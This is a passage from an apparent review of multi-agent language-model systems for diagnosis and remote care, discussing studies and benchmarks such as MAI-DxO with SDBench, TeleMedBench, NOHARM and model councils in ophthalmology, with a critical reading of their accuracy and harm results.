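For example, the five copies might each name one diagnosis for the woman with the cough: "pulmonary embolism" twice, "blood clot in the lung" twice and "acute bronchitis" once. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The sum is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72, and dividing by log₂ 2 = 1 leaves it unchanged. Counting the three wordings separately would give a score of 0.96. If all five copies named the same condition, the score would be 0.

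The system flags every score above 0.5, so it would flag this case although four of the five copies agree. A more serious problem is that the formula pools all the names when each copy lists several diagnoses. If all five copies gave the same list of three conditions, each condition would have a share of one third and the score would be 1, the maximum, despite complete agreement. This may be why the average score in the test was 0.93. An average that high means at least 85% of the cases must have been above the threshold, and flagging nearly every patient does little to help a supervisor decide which cases to check. Comparing only the top diagnosis from each copy would remove the distortion, though the threshold would probably have to rise as well. Even then, a low score would not mean that the diagnosis is right, since five copies of one model can repeat the same mistake.

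Finally, the diagnostician runs once more without randomness and writes the report, with access to a simple tool for checking drug interactions. The supervisor agent approves the report or returns it with comments. The supervisor also receives the uncertainty flag, but it may reject a report only for a clinical safety concern. After three rejections, the system returns no diagnosis. A real service would then need to escalate the case to a clinician.

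Srivastava and colleagues tested the checklist and the repeated diagnoses on 150 cases, using Llama 3.1 70B. They left the supervisor out.

| | Checklist items covered, of 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist, one list of diagnoses (baseline) | 2.4 | 38.0% |
| Checklist, one list | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Checklist, five lists pooled | 6.7 | 49.3% |

Without the checklist, the baseline nurse agent covered fewer than three of the eight items before handing over. The checklist largely fixed this. The 11.3-percentage-point gain in accuracy is much weaker evidence for the design, because a judge model marked a case correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the output, and the full system's output contained five lists while the baseline's contained one. The checklist on its own lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, but that is only eight cases and could be chance. The entropy score could not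 have changed any answer, because there was no supervisor to receive the flag. Srivastava and colleagues did not test five pooled lists without the checklist, so the extra guesses may account for the whole gain.

The patients in this test were language models, each working from a question in MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. Exam writers include the facts that lead to the answer and have little reason to include others, so when a patient was asked where the pain spreads, the exam question may not have contained the answer. That could be one reason longer histories did not help.

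Simulated patients also behave differently from real ones. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which people consulted a language model about a medical scenario, and a repeat with other language models in place of the people. The simulated participants chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, more often than the real participants did. Their scores on a scenario only weakly predicted real participants' scores on it.

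### When the doctor agent receives a wrong suggestion

An upstream agent's mistake does less harm if the next agent can resist it. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly by simulating a human who interrupts with advice. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could order tests. It could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more turns. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, and the cases again came from MedQA.

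The doctor agent stated its best diagnosis after every turn, which let the researchers find the turns where the diagnosis changed most in meaning. At one of these turns, they inserted a suggestion to consider a particular specialty and type of disease. An agent that knew the correct diagnosis wrote the suggestion, making it right or wrong as instructed and giving reasons in some cases but not in others.

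In the main comparison, which used 50 cases, the doctor agent was right 50% of the time without a suggestion. A correct suggestion raised this to 56%, or 60% if it came with reasons. A wrong suggestion lowered it to 48%, with or without reasons. That drop is a single case and could easily be due to chance.

Two further comparisons gave conflicting results. In 25 cases where the diagnosis had shifted sharply during both conversations, a wrong suggestion during the patient conversation cut accuracy from 60% to 32% (from 15 correct cases to 8). In the other comparison, which covered 1,061 scenarios and always introduced the suggestion just after the patient conversation, wrong suggestions did not reduce accuracy. It was 25.4% with no suggestion, 26.9% with a wrong one and 29.7% with a wrong one that included reasons. Baseline accuracy ranges from 19% to 60% across the paper's tables, so none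 of these figures deserves much weight alone.

Timing may explain the difference. A suggestion that arrives while the doctor agent is still questioning the patient can change the agent's questions. In one transcript, about a baby with a swollen abdomen, a suggestion of a tumour led the doctor agent to ask about lumps, bruising and paleness, and it missed the signs of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. Plausibility seems to matter too, since three suggestions of diabetes had no visible effect on the questions the agent asked a patient with a rectal mass. A believable but wrong early impression from the triage agent is therefore the concern for a team with separate roles. Developers could reduce the risk by withholding that impression until another agent has finished taking the history.

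Liu and colleagues assumed that agents communicate without errors, and their doctor agent could still question the patient after a bad suggestion. An agent further down a chain often receives a conclusion and has nobody to ask. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this by showing Gemini 2.5 models a false flag that appeared to come from an automated pre-screening system. They report that the models adopted the flagged wrong answer in 38% of cases. Across three sets of text cases, the flag raised adoption by 22 to 53 percentage points, depending on the cases and the model. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 are now old models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

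### TeleMedBench: scoring the whole consultation

An assistant can diagnose correctly and still prescribe the wrong drug, frighten the patient or record the wrong follow-up date. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores complete online consultations. Of its 996 cases, 579 come from published case reports and teaching materials and 417 from real Chinese teleconsultations. A language model plays the patient from a script that includes worries and questions to raise. The doctor agent must take the history, open earlier test results, respond to the worries, record prescriptions, referrals and follow-up plans, and write a clinical note.

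Language models do most of the scoring, in three blocks:

- Clinical decisions cover the diagnosis, tests, medicines, procedures, referral and follow-up. Models drafted the reference answers, and at least two physicians reviewed each case. Every part that applies has to be acceptable.
- Consultation quality covers whether the agent answered the patient's concerns, gave consistent and medically accurate advice, and avoided needless repetition and invented facts.
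- Tool use covers whether the agent made the right tool calls without errors, whether its records matched the conversation, and whether the note had the required structure.

A consultation succeeds overall only if it passes all three blocks. The percentages below are for five of the models on the 579 published cases.

| | Clinical decisions | Consultation quality | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
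| GPT-6 Astra | 30.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.5 | 87.1 | 67.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.1 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 78.2 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 43.1 | 36.9 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in the main comparison, and no model exceeded 25.0% on the Chinese cases. A single doctor agent conducted each consultation and wrote the note, so the results are a baseline for role-split teams, not a test of them.

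The overall rates are close to the product of the three block rates. For GPT-6 Astra, the product is 0.302 × 0.870 × 0.879, or 23.1%, and the actual rate is 23.4%. A consultation that passed one block was therefore about as likely as any other to pass the rest, as if the blocks were independent steps in a chain of roles.

The two models with the best clinical decisions in the table failed nearly every consultation, for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 completed 97% of consultations without a tool error, but only 17% of its notes had the required structure. The structure check does not measure whether a note is accurate or complete, so failing it does not mean a patient was harmed. A badly structured note would matter more in a team of agents, where the next agent may look for warfarin only in the field for current medicines. MiniMax's failures were more worrying, because in 54% of its consultations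 it made at least one medical statement that the judges rated as moderately misleading or potentially harmful. It also wrote about two and a half times as much to each patient as GPT-6 Astra did. Across the models, those that asked and wrote more tended to make better clinical decisions but more factual errors, though this is only a correlation.

The best clinical score was below 50%, so every model would have failed most consultations even with perfect communication and paperwork. Medicines were the most common weakness. GPT-6 Astra's pass rates were 86% for referral, 67% for diagnosis, 52% for follow-up and 43% for medicines. Some of these failures may be due to the test itself, because published case reports favour complicated patients and the reference answers cannot list every reasonable plan. Zhu and colleagues also note that their simulated clinic does not check prescriptions for allergies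 or drug interactions.

A separate pharmacy agent would be meant to improve the weakest of these scores. Zhu and colleagues plan to release the 579 published cases. Testing a team with such an agent and a single agent on these cases, using the same model for both, would show whether the team gains more on medicines than it loses through the extra handoffs.

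## Microsoft's diagnostic panel: five roles checking one diagnosis

Most role-split teams give each stage of a consultation to a different agent, but Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) divides a single stage, the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, June 2025) introduced MAI-DxO together with SDBench, a benchmark in which a doctor or an AI system has to work out an illness step by step, choosing each question or test based on the last answer.

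### Five doctors played by one model

The panel has five roles:

- Dr Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after every new finding.
- Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best tell those conditions apart.
- Dr Challenger is the devil's advocate. It looks for anchoring (sticking to an early idea), points to evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
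- Dr Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. Developers can add a budget tracker, which estimates the cost of the tests and lets the panel cancel some of them.

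One language model plays all five doctors. Every role works from the same conversation, which avoids the losses that occur at handoffs. But the roles also share the model's blind spots, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated. Unlike a checker that only rereads the case, Dr Challenger can request a test, and the result comes from outside the model. That result can expose a mistake that all five roles share, provided the model requests the right test.

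### A case from first question to diagnosis

Nori and colleagues ran the panel on a case the day the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it, 26 June 2025, and they print the full transcript. The patient, a 63-year-old woman, was breathless and swollen, and had thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in her chest and around her heart and blood vessels.

The panel began with three rounds of five questions, including one about every medicine the patient was taking. Her list included desmopressin, which she had started eight days earlier. The panel asked why, and learned that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that makes people pass too much urine.

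It then ranked three conditions: IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that causes scar-like growths), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare disease in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues) and lymphoma. The panel considered a blood test for IgG4 decisive, and Dr Test-Chooser added some cheap general blood tests. Dr Challenger said that bone involvement would make Erdheim-Chester disease more likely, but agreed that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. Dr Stewardship approved the order.

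The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of the list and IgG4-related disease to the bottom. It ordered a needle biopsy of the tissue around a kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a BRAF gene mutation. Dr Challenger warned that the biopsy might still point to lymphoma, in which case the X-rays would help to distinguish it from Erdheim-Chester disease. All three results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease, and the panel correctly gave that diagnosis. It repeated the diagnosis when given a standard prompt to check whether it was sure.

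Dr Challenger, the devil's advocate, contributed mainly by raising the question of the bones, which the panel X-rayed one round later. Its part was modest because Erdheim-Chester disease was already second on the list, and the result that changed the ranking came from a test chosen to confirm the leading diagnosis.

The transcript also shows a gap in the panel's safety checks. Dr Stewardship approved the biopsy because a rule required tissue proof, and no role mentioned the risk of bleeding. Nori and colleagues want the panel to limit invasive tests, but none of the five roles is responsible for checking a procedure against the patient's medicines. If the 74-year-old woman on warfarin needed the same biopsy, a clinician might have to notice the bleeding risk.

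### How SDBench scores a diagnosis

SDBench contains 304 consecutive cases that the journal published between 2017 and 2025 to teach doctors about difficult diagnoses. Each case starts with a two- or three-sentence summary. A gatekeeper, the language model o4-mini, has the complete case file, including the final diagnosis. It reveals a finding only in response to a specific request, such as an order for a named blood count rather than "blood work".

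Another model, o3, scores the final answer on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. In-house physicians also graded 112 of the answers. They disagreed with o3's score on five, and thought it was too strict on four of those.

The researchers also estimated what each diagnosis would cost. A visit costs $300 however many questions it includes, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 list. This scoring favors a system that asks everything it can before ordering tests.

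For comparison, 21 physicians in the US and UK worked on the cases through a chat window. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They received only the 56 most recent cases, which the panel's developers had not looked at until the design was final. On average, each physician completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
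|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels on o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's lead over the physicians holds when both are compared on the same cases. The AI figures in the table cover all 304 cases, but on the 56 given to the physicians, the panel with no budget limit was right 83.9% of the time. The best physician reached 41%.

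The comparison with o3 alone is more relevant to whether splitting roles helps, and the panel's main advantage over o3 was lower cost. With no budget limit, the panel cut the average cost per case by 40% but solved only about ten more of the 304 cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved more with other models. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and the weakest models gained the most.

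One case shows how the panel could save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. On the panel, Dr Hypothesis considered poisons within the hospital in the first round, and the panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported the correct diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

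### Objections to the comparison

Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models and other online sources because the physicians could have found the published cases online, and because some search engines display AI-generated answers. They accepted that generalists would normally refer many such patients to specialists. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues are a central part of modern practice, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

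Microsoft has since tested part of this objection in a new version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that physicians were right 36.1% of the time with reference materials and roughly 22% without them. The panel scored 83.2%, so references narrowed the gap from about 61 percentage points to 47. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the new study still compared the panel with individual physicians, not with specialist teams. The researchers expect specialists to do better than generalists.

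The choice of cases is a more serious problem for remote care. None of the 304 patients in SDBench was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. Suspecting Erdheim-Chester disease is useful when the evidence supports it, but if the system also suspects rare diseases in people with ordinary coughs, it will send many of them for needless tests.

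The *Science* version adds cases from emergency department admissions, which are more typical. The panel was right in 80.3% of them and the physicians in 46.8%, a smaller lead than on the journal's cases. But people admitted to hospital don't represent those who contact a telemedicine service well.

In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "not available" when someone requested a result that the published case did not include. That answer revealed which lines of enquiry were off track, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses, including both real and invented findings, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

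The Erdheim-Chester case still gives some reason for doubt. The transcript marks four findings as invented: the normal IgG4 level, the appearance of the biopsy, the appearance of the bone X-rays, and the confirmation of central diabetes insipidus, a known feature of the disease. Of the findings that settled the diagnosis, only the BRAF mutation came from the published case. A gatekeeper that has been given the diagnosis will tend to make up textbook results, whereas real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue and real X-rays can be ambiguous. The physicians and the single models had the same gatekeeper, so this doesn't obviously favour the panel, but it probably makes ordering the right test look more decisive than it would be in a clinic.

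### Did the roles do the work?

A panel that debates every step generates more text than a single model with a short prompt, and the extra computing might improve the answers regardless of the roles. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 per case, which is trivial beside the price of the diagnostic tests, so a hospital could afford the panel. Finding out why the panel performs better would take a comparison with a single model given equal computing, and ablations, which remove one component at a time. In their 2025 paper, they made no equal-computing comparison and never removed a role, but they did vary other parts of the system, which gives some indirect evidence.

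The clearest result is that adding the budget tracker halved the cost of the tests, while the panel solved about six fewer cases. Watching costs therefore seems to save money with a small loss of accuracy, though this comparison tested the tracker, not Dr Stewardship.

Running several panels and combining their answers solved about 11 more cases than running one, which was about as large as the gain from adding the roles to o3. The roles were the same, so the gain came from repetition. However, the combined panels also ordered more tests, so they had more evidence as well as more computing.

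The weak baseline is another difficulty. The single model's prompt contained instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, along with an explanation of the format. It included nothing about cost, ranking possible conditions or looking for evidence against the leading idea. The panel also had a limit of three tests per round, and its transcript includes the prompt to reconsider before finishing. A single model given all these instructions, without the separate roles, might save as much money. Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed, and credit Dr Hypothesis and Dr Challenger with making the panel look for contrary evidence. That is a reasonable interpretation of the transcripts, but it cannot separate the effect of the roles from the effect of their instructions.

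The two models that did not gain significantly in accuracy from the panel, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which already work through a problem at length before answering. Perhaps the debate mainly gives other models a chance to do the same. Nori and colleagues suggest instead that the reasoning models had less room to improve because they started from high scores. The choice of model mattered more than the panel, since moving from GPT-4o to o3 without the panel raised accuracy by 29 points.

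Other researchers now use MAI-DxO for comparison. *GraphDx* (2026) compares it with a plain prompt and a rival design on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3, keeping the simulated patient, test results and judge the same for all three methods. This is fairer than comparing scores from different papers, but it tests whole designs, so it cannot show which role helps. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to give researchers SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator. They could then run the panel without Dr Challenger and see how many correct diagnoses it loses.

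### Newer models and real patients

The models in the 2025 paper are now old. The *Science* version used GPT-5 for its main results, and results improved further with GPT-5.5, but newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have overtaken both. The 11-point average gain is therefore a poor guide to what the panel would add today, particularly if strong models continue to benefit less from it. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that performance in the new study still depended heavily on the underlying model, and that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases. Lower cost may be the more lasting advantage, since a version of the panel designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

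*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) introduces EDBench-CP, a newer benchmark that avoids some of SDBench's weaknesses. It replays real emergency department visits for chest pain. The agent requests one test or examination at a time from the evidence the treating team obtained, and only the judge sees the discharge diagnosis. Unlike SDBench, EDBench-CP also reports how often an agent misses a dangerous condition. Neither benchmark follows the patient into treatment, where bad management advice could cause harm even after a correct diagnosis.

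Microsoft's next step is a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will test the system's ability to triage people in emergency department waiting rooms. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The waiting room will include people with minor complaints, so the study could provide the false-alarm rate that SDBench could not.

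## The NOHARM study: measured harm and review by a second model

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a benchmark that scores advice about tests, treatment and follow-up by the harm it could do to the patient. ARISE, a network of clinicians and data scientists at Stanford and Harvard, published the first version in December 2025 and a thoroughly revised one in July 2026. For the revised version, ARISE also tested whether a second model can improve the first model's advice, and whether physicians make good use of an AI assistant.

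### From real consultations to a list of rated actions

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's chart. The researchers started with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a reply. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from a sample, and specialists reviewed them, with a single rejection excluding a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, such as cardiology, dermatology and nephrology. Physicians rewrote details that did not affect the clinical problem so that nobody could identify the patients.

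For each case, specialists also chose ten small changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, that should leave the right advice unchanged. These 1,000 variants test whether a model's advice also stays the same. Weaker models' scores fell by a larger proportion on the variants.

To score free-text advice, the researchers needed a list of what a model might recommend. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, some deliberately inappropriate, and a physician merged the duplicates with the help of two models. That left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians then rated every action independently on a scale from 1 to 9:

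- 7 to 9 means that a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission.
- 4 to 6 means that the experts were unsure or saw the benefits and harms as balanced.
- 1 to 3 means that a doctor should not recommend the action, so recommending it is an error of commission.

An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Errors are severe for actions rated 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7. An action reaches the severe level only if all three raters put it there. For the 74-year-old woman with a cough, raters might give a 9 to seeing her in person if she could have sepsis, and a 1 to starting clarithromycin without a plan to monitor her warfarin.

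The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of recall (how much of the appropriate care a plan includes) and precision (how much of what it recommends is appropriate). Severe, moderate and mild items have weights of 24, 8 and 1. For example, a case with one critical action, two moderately important ones and four minor ones has a total weight of 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A plan that covers everything except one moderately important action has a recall of 36/44, or 82%. If it also recommends one moderately harmful action, its precision is 36/(36 + 8), or 82%, so its score is also 82%. A plan that leaves out the critical action scores zero for the case. The benchmark reduces recall for very long answers, since a model could otherwise raise its score by listing everything.

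One language model grades by extracting the recommended actions and matching them to the list, and another corrects its mistakes. On 1,410 ratings by three physicians, this automatic grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78).

### Severe errors and what they leave out

The researchers tested 20 general-purpose language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools did better than the general models. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims that the company's own tool, LiSA, had the 2.9% rate and the highest overall score, 86.15%. Doximity's *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* reports that the company's tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both pages are advertisements, and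 the differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant.

Such differences are hard to establish because the benchmark's 1,100 tasks include variants of the same cases, and a model that fails on one version usually fails on the others. The researchers put the correlation between versions of a case at about 0.5 to 0.85, so the tasks provide roughly as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated cases. With that many cases, an observed rate of 2.9% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%.

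For comparison, the researchers scored an answer that only offered reassurance, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. AMBOSS takes this as a reminder that inaction is rarely the safest option. That is fair for these patients, whose doctors had found their cases puzzling enough to consult a specialist. But a telemedicine service also hears from many people with colds, for whom reassurance may be the right treatment.

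More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Reassurance alone omits every critical action, so the 37% figure implies that about 37% of the cases include at least one. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical action in about 20% of all cases, or roughly half of the cases that included one. The same calculation gives about 6% for the best system.

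Agents with narrow roles are poorly placed to catch omissions, so a team of them needs at least one reviewer whose job is to check the whole record for anything the plan leaves out.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the share of omissions. The grader can count an action as missing when the plan implies it without stating it. It also scores only recommendations that match the list, so it would miss a dangerous suggestion that nobody foresaw. It doesn't miss omissions in this way, because only actions on the list can count as omitted.

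The rates describe potential harm on written cases, and nobody followed the advice. The researchers caution against reading the figures as rates of harm in real care. In a clinic, a doctor might notice a missing test, or the patient might come back. The cases were also limited to outpatients with mostly non-urgent problems, judged by the standards of academic medical centres. Good results on them therefore don't show that a model can recognise an emergency such as a heart attack.

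Physician ratings make this kind of test expensive to extend to other settings. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing them with ratings from a jury of language models, which would allow much larger tests. But the jury could share the blind spots of the models it grades, and an action they all overlook would never be counted as an omission.

### Three ways to add a reviewer

The ARISE researchers tried three arrangements:

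- In self-review, a model revises its own answer.
- In a serial chain, a second model revises the first model's answer.
- In a parallel ensemble, several models answer independently, and an integrator combines their answers into one.

Each later model received everything the earlier ones had received and written. This avoids the information loss that occurs when agents pass on only a summary, but a reviewer in a chain then receives the first answer before it has produced its own. Every model considered the whole consultation, and no arrangement split the work by clinical role, so the results apply to cross-checking and not to the separation of triage, diagnosis and pharmacy.

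Adding a reviewer could reduce harm, and teams that mixed models from different providers did better than models reviewing themselves, as one would expect if models tend to repeat their own mistakes when they reread their answers. The gains depended on a strong model giving the final answer. The three highest-scoring teams all finished with GPT-5.5, and some teams scored lower than their best member did alone. The researchers warn against combining models without considering their order or relative strength. A weak reviewer that can rewrite an answer can remove sound advice, just as a checker that overrules the first agent can turn correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

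Comparing a team with its best member is a demanding test, and the right one for a hospital that could use that member alone. If GPT-5.5 revises a weaker model's answer, the result will probably be better than the original, but that alone doesn't justify keeping the weaker model in the team. To show that the weaker model contributes, the team has to outperform GPT-5.5 working alone.

Across all the models, those with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to do better on NOHARM. But among the stronger half, general capability had almost no relation to the rate of severe errors. A model's reputation for mathematics or conversation is therefore a poor reason to choose it for the final review of a treatment plan.

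### Councils of four models in ophthalmology

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare teams of models with both their average and their best members. The researchers tested 12 models on 100 vignettes about eye disease. They mixed models from four companies in each of three councils of four: one of expensive flagship models, one of faster and cheaper models, and one of open-source models.

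The four members of a council first answered separately, each giving a diagnosis, four alternatives and five management steps. Each member then ranked all four answers, including its own, with authorship hidden. Finally, the member acting as chair used the answers and rankings to write the council's answer, with instructions to favour the higher-ranked views where members disagreed.

Claude Opus 4.6, which was not on any council, graded the answers against reference answers from ophthalmologists. An answer counted as harmful if its diagnosis or management plan could plausibly hurt the patient. A second judge, o4-mini, repeated the grading. The figures are percentages of the 100 vignettes. "Best member" means the council member that did best on that row's measure.

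| | Council | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis** | | | |
| Flagship | 95 | 90.8 | 95 |
| Fast | 96 | 86.5 | 95 |
| Open-source | 91 | 83.2 | 92 |
| **Harmful answer, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge** | | | |
| Flagship | 10 | 22.5 | 7 |
| Fast | 16 | 31.8 | 9 |
| Open-source | 22 | 38.5 | 28 |
| **Harmful answer, o4-mini as judge** | | | |
| Flagship | 19 | 33.2 | 16 |
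| Fast | 21 | 38.5 | 13 |
| Open-source | 36 | 45.0 | 32 |

Misaghi and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the average member, which every council won by a statistically significant margin. The benefit mostly disappears against the best member, which no council beat by more than one point on diagnosis. Only the open-source council was safer than its safest member, and that result reversed under the second judge. Under either judge, GPT-5.2 alone was significantly safer than the fast council it belonged to.

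The average is a reasonable comparison for a clinic that does not know which model is best. But both judges rated the GPT model as the safest member of its council by a wide margin, so a test of this size would have been enough to identify it. Misaghi and colleagues accept that a council may not be worth its extra cost and delay when one very strong model is available. They think councils are more useful when a clinic has to rely on cheap or open-source models.

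In the case-by-case comparison, the council was safer than a weak member, Claude Haiku 4.5, but less safe than a strong one, GPT-5.2. Haiku alone gave a harmful answer on 55 vignettes. The council gave a safe answer on 39 of those and introduced no harm where Haiku had been safe. Compared with GPT-5.2 alone, the same council averted harm on one vignette and introduced it on eight. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberating with weaker models made GPT-5.2's good answers worse.

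Councils sometimes rejected a correct diagnosis that one of their members had offered. The flagship council got five diagnoses wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro had been right about four of them. A different chair or a different way of settling disagreements might have prevented those errors. Misaghi and colleagues chose each chair by its position on a public leaderboard for chatbots and did not test alternatives.

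In other cases, none of the models gave a safe answer for the council to choose. The four open-source models gave harmful answers on 31%, 28%, 45% and 50% of the vignettes. If these failures were independent, all four models would have failed together on about 2 vignettes in 100. The council gave harmful answers on 22 vignettes, and at most seven of those had a safe answer from any member. All four models therefore gave harmful answers on at least 15 vignettes, more than seven times the expected number, even though four different companies had developed them.

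Shared training data could explain this, but so could the vignettes, because some are harder for any model and an error in a reference answer would make all four models look wrong. Whatever the cause, a council whose chair only chooses among its members' answers could not have avoided those failures. To avoid them, a service would need information from outside the team, such as a clinician's examination.

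Mixing providers may still help. Misaghi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2026) in which teams of doctor agents from different companies diagnosed rare diseases better than teams from a single company, mainly by recovering correct diagnoses that the single-company teams had missed. Misaghi and colleagues did not test a single-company council, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement over the average member came from mixing providers.

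Of the councils' harmful answers, 60.4% had only errors of omission, compared with 44.5% for individual models. But the councils gave fewer harmful answers overall, so answers that were harmful only because of an omission fell from 13.8% of all answers for individual models to 9.7% for councils. Those that were harmful only because of an error of commission fell proportionally more, from 7.0% to 3.0%.

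Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberation favours recommendations the members agree on, so a useful step that only one member proposed may drop out. The format probably contributed too, because the four members could propose up to 20 management steps between them, but the chair's answer had room for only five. A team meant to prevent omissions could have its chair explain why it dropped any step that a member had called urgent.

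The evidence on harm is weaker than on diagnosis. The two judges agreed closely on which diagnoses were correct (kappa 0.86), but only moderately on which answers were harmful (0.60) and poorly on how severe the harm was (0.37). No physician checked the judges' grades systematically. The vignettes covered conditions that a general ophthalmologist should recognise, which left little room for diagnosis to improve. The models are several generations old, and the flagship council gained the least over its average member, so councils of current models may gain even less.

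### Physicians with an AI assistant

In a role-split team where a clinician has final authority, the last reviewer is a person. The ARISE researchers studied this step in a randomised trial with 101 US physicians, most of them in internal medicine, family medicine or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote an assessment and a management plan for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

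- Conventional resources, meaning internet searches and medical reference works without AI tools.
- A chat assistant running on GPT-5.4, the strongest model available at the time.
- Any resource they liked, including the chat assistant and commercial clinical tools.

Every physician worked under every condition (a crossover design), so differences in skill between them largely cancel out. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and scored the 606 plans with the same lists and automatic grader used for the models.

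Physicians wrote significantly better plans with the assistant than with conventional resources, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out valuable actions the assistant had recommended, and sometimes included valuable actions it had missed. The researchers estimate that combining the physicians' plans with the assistant's would have outscored either alone.

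Physicians with access to the assistant messaged it in 220 of 404 cases (54%), although they may have used another AI tool in some of the others. When they did message it, they sent a median of one message. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans, so persuading physicians to chat more would not necessarily help. Physicians who used AI did better than those who did not, but this comparison was not randomised, and those who chose to use AI may have been more skilled or more careful, or may have had easier cases.

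The estimate for combined plans is best read as an upper limit, because it adds the suggestions that expert raters considered valuable, and physicians don't have those ratings when deciding which suggestions to follow. A physician who accepted every suggestion would also accept the assistant's mistakes, a danger other researchers have measured in trials with deliberately faulty advice. The ARISE trial mainly shows the opposite problem, in which physicians receive good advice but don't include it in the plan.

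The grading may also have been harder on the physicians than on the models. An experienced doctor writing a quick plan may omit the advice to return if symptoms worsen, which the grader can count as an omission, while language models tend to include such advice. The correction for length does not solve this, because it penalises long answers but does not compensate short ones. The physicians also could not examine the patient or read the full chart, where they may have an advantage over the models. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly cautions that most research comparing physicians with AI uses written cases, and that good results on those do not establish safety in real care.

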